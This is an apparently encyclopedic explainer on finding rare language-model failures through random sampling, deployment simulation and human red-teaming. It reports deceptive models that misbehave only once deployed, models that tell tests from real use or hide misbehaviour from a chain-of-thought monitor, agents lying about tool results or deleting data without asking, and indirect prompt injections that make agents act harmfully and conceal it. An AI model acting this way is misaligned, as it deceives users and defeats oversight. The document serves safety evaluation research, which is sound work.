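# Adversarial search and random sampling as ways of finding rare failures in language models

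## What a rare failure is and the two ways of looking for one

Adversarial search and random sampling are two ways of testing a language model for rare failures, which are bad outputs that the model produces so seldom that a small test will probably miss them. Given an input, such as a question or a conversation, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. In random sampling, a tester runs the model on inputs from a stated source, usually one that resembles real use, and counts the bad outputs. In adversarial search, the tester chooses, by hand or with an algorithm, inputs that look likely to make the model fail. Organised adversarial search is commonly called red-teaming.

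Both methods find failures, but they provide evidence about different quantities, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

### Three quantities

A language model $\pi$ takes an input $x$ and produces an output $y$. It usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same input can lead to different outputs. This is written $y \sim \pi(x)$. A stated rule $c$ defines what counts as a failure, with $c(x,y)=1$ if the output is unacceptable and $c(x,y)=0$ if it is fine. In practice, a judge, either a person or a second model, applies the rule and can make mistakes.

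The first quantity belongs to a single input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi(x)}[\,c(x,y)=1\,]$$

In words: if someone sent the same prompt over and over, this is the share of answers that would break the rule.

The failure rate averages this over the deployment distribution $D$, the mix of inputs that the model will meet in real use:

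$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,p(x)\,]$$

This is the chance that the next message from a real user produces a failure. The worst case ignores the mix of inputs altogether:

$$W = \max_{x}\; p(x)$$

The worst-case risk is the elicitation probability of the most damaging possible input. An input that nobody has ever sent counts as much as the most common one.

The worst case is taken over inputs only, because almost any language model can produce a bad output. A model gives every token a probability above zero, so any text can follow any prompt unless the sampling procedure cuts off the unlikely tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, therefore hold that safe deployment depends on how often such events occur.

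Jones and colleagues add two measures for a batch of $n$ inputs from the deployment distribution. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability in the batch. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each input gets one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 10,000 prompts each fail on average once in 10,000 tries, the worst-query risk is 0.01 percent, but the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt is run once, is about 63 percent.

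### Rare prompts and rare answers

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in at least two ways. One prompt in a million may make the model fail every time while the rest are harmless, in which case the failure is rare over inputs. Or every prompt may make the model fail once in a million answers, in which case the failure is rare over outputs. Research on rare failures has split between these two kinds.

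Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the case where only the inputs vary. Their models always take the most probable token, a setting known as temperature 0, so the same input always gives the same output. Every $p(x)$ is then either 0 or 1, and the failure rate is the share of inputs that fail. Models can still fail without randomness in their outputs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5 percent at temperature 0 in its calibration tests of the model Gemma-3N-E4B-it, and no temperature setting brought the rate to zero.

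Yang and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the model's own random choices lead it into a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking a single answer per request can miss many failures. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests, without the special wording ("jailbreaks") that people use to get around a model's safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

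Some of that rise could come from errors by the judge, which was itself a model. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and each request gets 10,000 answers, it would flag at least one answer for about 63 percent of requests even if the model never failed. But if the judge errs about equally often on every model, its false alarms can account for at most 17.9 percent of requests on any of them, the figure for Olmo, so they can't explain most of the Llama result.

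Failures can also cluster on the same inputs across many models. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports how 34 models answered a set of medical questions. All 34 got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them made an error that the study classes as high-risk. On several questions, the high-risk error rate averaged above 60 percent across six ways of setting up the models, including ones that supplied evidence. These failures are not rare, but the pattern matters for rare ones too, because a test set that happens to omit the few bad questions will make a model look much safer than it is.

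Whether failures are rare over inputs or over outputs affects how a tester should use a fixed budget. Repeating the same prompt is wasted effort if failures are rare over inputs and the model is deterministic. If failures are rare over outputs, sampling one answer to each of many prompts will show the average failure rate, but not which prompts are more likely to produce failures.

### Why one in a million is a large number

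OpenAI (2025) stated in July of that year that users sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million means

$$2.5 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 2{,}500$$

failures a day. OpenAI gave a figure of 3 billion messages that August, which makes it 3,000. The present volume is probably higher, since OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* counts more than 1 billion users, against "over half a billion" in the July statement. To get below one expected failure a day at 2.5 billion messages, the rate would have to fall below four in ten billion.

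The chance of at least one failure depends on whether messages are independent of one another, but the expected number of failures does not. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and treat the product, 1, as both the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one. The product approximates that chance only when it is much smaller than 1. Here, if the queries are independent, the chance is about 63 percent. For ChatGPT the difference hardly matters, because a day without a failure would be practically impossible.

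Evaluation sets are much smaller, usually hundreds to thousands of queries according to Jones and colleagues. If a failure occurs at a rate of one in a million, a thousand random queries have about one chance in a thousand of showing it. Developers can therefore see no failures in testing and then encounter one on the first day of release, even if users send the same kinds of input as the test contained.

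Whether 2,500 failures a day is tolerable depends on what the rule $c$ counts. It may well be tolerable if $c$ counts clumsy or mildly rude answers. Yang and colleagues consider a model that acts as an agent, running code and calling other services, where a single failure could delete a production database or make a payment that nobody can reverse.

### Worst-case search and high-stakes reliability

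The search for worst-case inputs came into machine learning largely through image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by adding a barely visible change, computed to maximise the network's error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a fast way to produce such pictures and trained a network on them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took up the idea in his writing on worst-case guarantees, arguing that good average behaviour is not enough for a system that could do irreversible damage in a single failure.

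Christiano's thinking also lies behind the project that this literature returns to most often. Daniel Ziegler of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that the project's framing drew on Christiano's division of the alignment problem. One part is that people find it hard to tell good actions from bad ones, and so to give a good training signal. The other is avoiding catastrophes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, deal with the second part, and define a high-stakes reliability setting by three ingredients:

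1. A baseline system $\pi$ that takes inputs $x$ and produces outputs $y \sim \pi(x)$.
2. A notion of catastrophe, which is a yes/no rule $c(x,y)$. During training, people must be able to apply the rule safely to any new example. In deployment it is too slow or too expensive to apply to every output.
3. A measure of ordinary performance, $R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\,r(x,\pi(x))\,]$, where $r$ scores a single output and the average runs over normal inputs.

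The second item's limit on running $c$ is important because if a developer could run $c$ on every output, $c$ could serve as the filter and the model would not need to be reliable. The third item rules out a model that avoids failure by refusing every request. The goal is a modified system with far fewer catastrophes and nearly the same $R$. In Redwood's experiment, a catastrophe was a story continuation in which a character was injured.

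Ziegler and colleagues want the reduction to hold for two kinds of failure. Some failures appear only on inputs unlike those in training, because the world has changed or because somebody is attacking the system. Others occur on ordinary inputs, with a probability too low for training to have caught them. They note that a deceptive system could produce either kind. It could misbehave so rarely that a failure is unlikely in training but likely over a long deployment, or it could misbehave only on inputs that make clear it has been deployed.

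### One model with two flaws

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, distinguished two testing tasks before anyone applied them to chatbots. Failure search means finding one starting condition on which a system fails, and risk estimation means finding out how often it fails. They tested two simulated agents, one that drove a car and one that kept a humanoid body upright. Random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall by the humanoid, while a search guided by a learned predictor of failure needed 33. For the car, the medians were 1,000 and 5. The predictor had learned from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents, so the method depends on the final agent failing in related ways.

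They also describe a perfect search, which would find the input with the highest elicitation probability and try it repeatedly until the system fails. That is a benchmark for the following invented example. Suppose a model has two flaws. The first is diffuse, so any ordinary request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a bad answer. The second has a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the bad behaviour on. The trigger is a certain phrase that appears in one message in a billion, and the model fails every time it appears.

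| | Diffuse flaw | Trigger flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Highest elicitation probability | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Failures a day at 2.5 billion messages | 250,000 | 2.5 |
| Chance that 50,000 random requests show it | 99.3% | 0.005% |
| Average attempts needed by a perfect search | 10,000 | 1 |

Random sampling finds the diffuse flaw easily. A test of 50,000 requests should show about five failures, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Search has no advantage here, since no input is more likely to cause a failure than any other. Search is the better method for the trigger flaw. A random test would need about 700 million requests for an even chance of including the trigger phrase at least once, and even then the flaw would add only one part in 100,000 to the measured failure rate.

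The single attempt in the last row makes search look easier than it is, however, because it assumes that the searcher already knows where to look. If the phrase is five arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ candidates, and trying them all would take far longer than reading a billion real messages. A practical search needs a hint. For example, half of the phrase might already shift the model's probabilities a little, or the phrase might be one that an experienced tester would think to try. Without a hint, both methods will probably miss the trigger flaw.

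The diffuse flaw would also look different if it were rare over inputs. Suppose one request in 10,000, of no recognisable type, fails every time. The random test gives the same count as before. A search now has requests to find that always fail, and it may find one quickly. But as Yang and colleagues point out, finding an input that produces a failure does not establish how frequent the failure is, so the tester would not know whether such requests make up one in 10,000 of the traffic or one in a billion.

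The trigger flaw's failure rate also depends on the inputs the model receives. Wu and Hilton warn that rare inputs can become much more likely when the input distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, call the rarity of a failure "often relative". If somebody posts the phrase online and it starts to appear in one message in a million, the flaw will cause 2,500 failures a day instead of two or three, even though the model has not changed.

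## What random sampling can measure and what it costs

Random sampling measures the failure rate $F$. If a tester draws inputs independently from the deployment distribution and samples one answer to each, every answer has the same chance $p = F$ of being a failure, whether failures come from rare inputs or rare outputs. Elementary probability then determines what a given number of samples can establish.

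### The rule of three

One test misses a failure of rate $p$ with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers therefore has a 37 percent chance of staying out of sight through 1,000 tests.

After a clean test, the tester wants to know how high the rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

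$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If $n$ samples contain no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 percent of tests of this size. The true rate could be zero or just under the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

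Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and notes that regulators require its use when a drug trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against treating "zero events" as proof that a drug is safe, and tells reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed.

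The table applies the rule to language models. Its last column gives the expected number of failures a day across ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages if the true failure rate equals the bound.

| Failure rate to rule out | Reliability | Clean samples, 95% confidence | Clean samples, 99% confidence | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2.5 million |
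| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 30,000 | 46,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 300,000 | 460,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 2.5 billion | | 7.5 billion | 11.5 billion | 1 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, requires a sample ten times as large. To support a claim that fewer than one failure is expected in the next $N$ messages, a tester needs about $3N$ tests without a failure. For one day of ChatGPT traffic, the test would need about three days' worth of messages.

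Somebody must also judge every answer. At a minute per answer, 25 people would need a working year to judge 3 million, so large tests use a second model as the judge.

These sample sizes are also optimistic, because they are enough only if the test finds no failures. Suppose a developer wants to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 and runs 30,000 samples. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, will fail at least once about 26 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of no failures, the model would need a true rate of about 1 in 585,000. The developer can instead plan a larger test that allows one failure. With one failure in $n$ samples, the upper bound on the rate is about $4.7/n$, so 47,000 samples with at most one failure support the same claim as 30,000 with none.

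### When the sample contains failures

A few failures give only a rough estimate of the rate. If 100,000 samples contain two failures, the best estimate is 2 per 100,000, but the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 per 100,000. Redwood's injury project used a test of about this size, with 100,033 snippets.

The relative error in an estimated failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures found. Running more tests helps only because it finds more failures. With 100 failures, the confidence interval extends about 20 percent either side of the estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 10 million samples to find that many.

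Having few observed failures also makes it hard to compare models. Suppose an old model fails six times in 100,000 samples and its successor fails twice in the same number. The successor's observed failure rate is a third of the old model's, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 29 percent of the time even if their true rates were identical.

### Errors by the judge

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags 0.1 percent of acceptable outputs, which would make it a very good judge by most standards. A million outputs would contain about 10 real failures, but the judge would also flag about 1,000 acceptable outputs. Even if it caught every real failure, about 99 percent of its flags would be false, and the measured failure rate would be about 101 per 100,000, roughly 100 times the true rate.

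In general, if the judge catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable outputs, the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

For at least half of the flags to be real, $f$ can be no larger than about $s\,p$. In the example, that allows the judge at most one false alarm per 100,000 harmless outputs. Such a low rate is as hard to measure as any other rare failure. By the rule of three, confirming it takes about 300,000 outputs known to be harmless, with no false alarms among them.

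Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much either. If the tester knows only that $f$ lies between 0.09 and 0.11 percent, the corrected rate in the example could be anything from zero to 11 per 100,000. Having people review the 1,010 flagged outputs works better, and is far less work than reviewing all million, but it doesn't catch failures the judge passed. If the judge catches only a share $s$ of failures, a clean test bounds $s\,p$, and the bound on $p$ rises to $3/(sn)$. With a judge that misses half, 30,000 clean samples support a bound of 1 failure in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The tester also needs a stock of real failures to measure $s$, and these are scarce.

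### Independent draws from a matching source

The rule of three rests on two assumptions about the inputs. The draws must be independent, and they must come from the deployment distribution.

Repeated answers to the same prompts violate the first assumption. A tester who takes 100 answers to each of 300 prompts has 30,000 answers, but if few prompts trigger failures, the test supports a bound of only 1 in 100, because it has tried only 300 prompts. The problem is milder for replies within one conversation, where a model that goes wrong in one reply may well go wrong in the next five. It also arises when a tester collects a block of near-identical messages from a single program that sends thousands of them.

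Reusing a test set also makes the result unreliable. If developers find failures, train the model until those failures disappear, and then find none when they rerun the same inputs, the second result mostly reflects the repair. They would need fresh inputs to claim the $3/n$ bound.

The second assumption fails whenever the test inputs differ from those that users will send. Hand-written test questions differ from the start. Recorded traffic becomes less representative over time, as new features bring new kinds of request and attackers adapt their prompts to the new model. Even when the inputs cover the right topics, the measured rate can be wrong if the model can distinguish a test from real use and behaves better in the test. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

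### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot has something close to a sample of the deployment distribution, namely the conversations users had with the previous model. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had started to use them for testing, under the name Deployment Simulation. The procedure, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, has five steps:

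1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each listed kind, and take the share of replies it flags as the forecast for after release.
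5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The simulation covers one reply per conversation. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. The team used GPT-5 Thinking to check the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. The sample excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, along with business accounts, traffic from outside programs, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The measured rates therefore describe only part of what OpenAI's models do.

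Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Their other forecasts were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

The most quoted result covers kinds of disallowed content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, while the comparison method, Challenging Prompts, was correct 54 percent of the time. Challenging Prompts tests models on real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave.

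Those percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 out of 13 for Challenging Prompts, pooled over three releases. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective analyses. The exact 95 percent interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 64 to 99.8 percent. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without those three cases, the simulation is still ahead, with 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10, but 10 cases are too few to make that difference convincing. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, again counting only the larger changes, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

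Challenging Prompts did worse at forecasting the rates themselves. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime. Williams and colleagues had used earlier models to fit a curve that converted scores on such prompts into real-world rates, and for GPT-5.4 the curve gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. How often a model fails on hand-picked hard prompts depends on who picked them and when, and the link to ordinary traffic can weaken further once developers have trained against such prompts.

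The simulation had a tougher rival in the simplest forecast of all, that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. Some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Kind of misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
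| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. The team had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better and reports that the data did not support it. The registered comparison with Challenging Prompts favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes and says the result should not count as confirmatory. The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This is arguably the comparison a developer cares about, although nobody knows before release which rates will change.

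OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a misuse of the web browser tool, which occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. To trace such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, which removed any difference in the inputs. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the test set-up and the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' requests from one model to the next mattered less than the team had expected.

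These are all rates of flags, and nobody knows exactly how they relate to rates of real failures. The same graders worked before and after release, so a consistent bias would largely cancel out when the two rates are compared, though both would still be wrong. The graders flagged extremist content in GPT-5.2's real traffic only 0.8 times per 100,000, so their false alarms on that subject can hardly be more common than 1 in 100,000. A low flag rate doesn't limit how much the graders could have missed.

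### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, which ranged from maths problems to scenarios designed to elicit deception, the share was between 98.9 and 100 percent. The cues were mostly features of format, such as exam-style questions.

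The team also searched the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, for remarks about graders or oversight. It found them in 0.12 percent of real conversations, 0.08 percent of simulated ones and up to 76 percent of the traditional evaluations. A model could recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, but two different measures agree, which is good evidence that the simulation avoids the most obvious cues.

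Agents that use tools are harder to replay. When a model edits files or sends requests over a network, its next step depends on the results, and the files and services have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools' replies. This simulator has access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past replies. In a trial with GPT-5.5 on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 percent when it had them, where guessing would give 50 percent.

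OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 and above covers acts such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags in that range and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

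The monitor gave neither model a severity-4 flag, which means misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, this supports a rate below about 1 in 18,000 tasks, but only for behaviour the monitor would recognise. Whether it would recognise real cases is untested, because OpenAI says the only severity-4 flags so far have been false alarms or responses to artificial tests. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought, which the monitor reads. If the monitor therefore catches a smaller share of Astra's failures, the drop from 73 flags to 34 could be partly because Astra hides its failures better.

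Astra also showed more awareness of being tested. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain the gap. The near-perfect match OpenAI had found for GPT-5.2 in chat did not carry over to Astra on coding tasks.

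### A public substitute

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older OpenAI models. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of showing at least one case of a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.003 percent.

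Forecasts based on WildChat were usable, even though the dataset appears to be a poor match for present use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. In 63.9 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

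Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour tied to tools and longer tasks than for the rest, a difference that the averages don't show. Short chats from 2023 contain few requests of the kind that lead a model to misreport what a tool did, and replaying more of these chats would not make up for the shortage.

### Failures that nobody thought to look for

The person or program running an adversarial search needs some idea of what a failure looks like in order to steer towards one, and a set of hard prompts covers only the failures its makers had in mind. A random sample contains each kind of failure in proportion to its frequency, whether or not anybody has thought of it. For example, GPT-5.1 had learned to use the web browser to do arithmetic and behave as though it had searched for something, a failure called calculator hacking. A tester trying to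 provoke deception would have been very unlikely to start with arithmetic.

Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of replayed conversations would have found the habit before GPT-5.1's release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. The old conversations did not need to contain the habit, because GPT-5.1 produced it when answering them. It did so at a similar rate on WildChat conversations. But the audit found the habit in hindsight, and the habit was fairly common. The team calls the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

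An unknown failure can also appear in a sample without being noticed. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that the audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and allowed for up to 10 new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, the audit of 700,000 real conversations could rule out new kinds with a rate above 2.86 per 100,000, or about $20/n$. The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. Not knowing what to look for made the bound nearly seven times weaker, and it would be weaker still if the audit could miss a kind of misbehaviour that appears 10 times.

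For listed kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI says it can't expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages has only a 63 percent chance of containing at least one failure that occurs at that rate. With 2.5 billion messages a day, the same failure would occur 12,500 times a day. OpenAI recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for failures rarer than this. Angell and colleagues, among others, have developed ways to estimate rates too low for plain sampling.

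## Searching by hand: human red-teaming

When failures are too rare to appear in a random sample, a tester can ask people to cause them. The organiser has to decide whom to recruit, what to ask them for, how to pay them, what they see as they work and who judges the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them with human attackers, and found wide variation in all of these choices. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks, and the attackers included both crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, and licensed professionals.

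### An exercise from start to finish

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe an early exercise at Anthropic. They recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. In the instructions, they asked each person to talk with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". They suggested some topics but did not define harm. Before each attack, the attacker wrote a short description of the plan.

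The attackers did not know which of 12 models they were talking to. After every message they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave each message two chances to produce a failure, which nearly doubles the success rate per message when failures are rare. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end the attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations.

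### What Anthropic found in 2022

The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and in four types:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to show it the format
- the same model with 14 example conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless
- rejection sampling, in which the model wrote 16 replies and a second model picked the two least harmful
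- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained the model to write replies that the second model would score highly

The second model, called a preference model, had learned from the attackers' choices between pairs of replies. Ganguli and colleagues also used its scores to measure how well the attacks worked. By this measure, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. The 14 example conversations gave little protection, although earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts had suggested that they worked well. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, but they tended to resist attacks by giving evasive answers.

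The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size, even for the RLHF models. This makes the preference model's result less convincing, because RLHF had trained those models to score well on that same preference model. But the human ratings were noisy. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure.

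### Public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions in which members of the public attack models for prizes. Its agent challenge with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took place in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools. The organisers set 44 forbidden behaviours, such as disclosing another patient's medical records, and kept the models' names secret. Attackers saw each agent's response immediately. An automated judge ruled on submissions, and AISI staff decided appeals.

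Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 successes, or 3.5 percent. Every model failed on every behaviour at least once, but the success rates differed by more than a factor of four. A selection:

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
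| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

A follow-up competition focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers got Gemini to fail on all 37 behaviours included in the final count, and Opus on 13 of them.

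Requiring concealment lowered these rates considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other criteria. Gray Swan has since made the competition a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, mentions rounds as late as August 2026.

### Measures that rank systems differently

An attack success rate depends on what the organisers count as an attempt. In the follow-up competition, participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. For the 2025 challenge, Zou and colleagues give an overall success rate of 12.7 percent, but no model exceeded 6.5 percent in Gray Swan's count, so the two figures must be based on different units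 or weights.

Organisers can also count the share of goals that attackers eventually achieve. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers tried to make models disobey their higher-priority instructions. Against GPT-5-Mini, only 1.5 percent of attempts succeeded, but the workers made an average of 33 attempts per task and succeeded at least once on 36 percent of tasks. More attempts can push this share close to 100 percent. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues calculate that a prompt that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They criticise published comparisons between one method's success rate on a single try and another's rate of succeeding at least once in many tries.

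Other exercises measure the effort needed to find failures. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours and about $20,000 to find 386 injection strategies that worked against at least one model, or about 22 minutes and $52 per strategy. UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

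Time to the first success is a good measure for universal jailbreaks because the first one may unlock many harmful answers with little extra effort. But it depends on the skill of a few experts and on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI needed 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that protects one subject heavily could therefore have a long time to first success on that subject and a short one on others.

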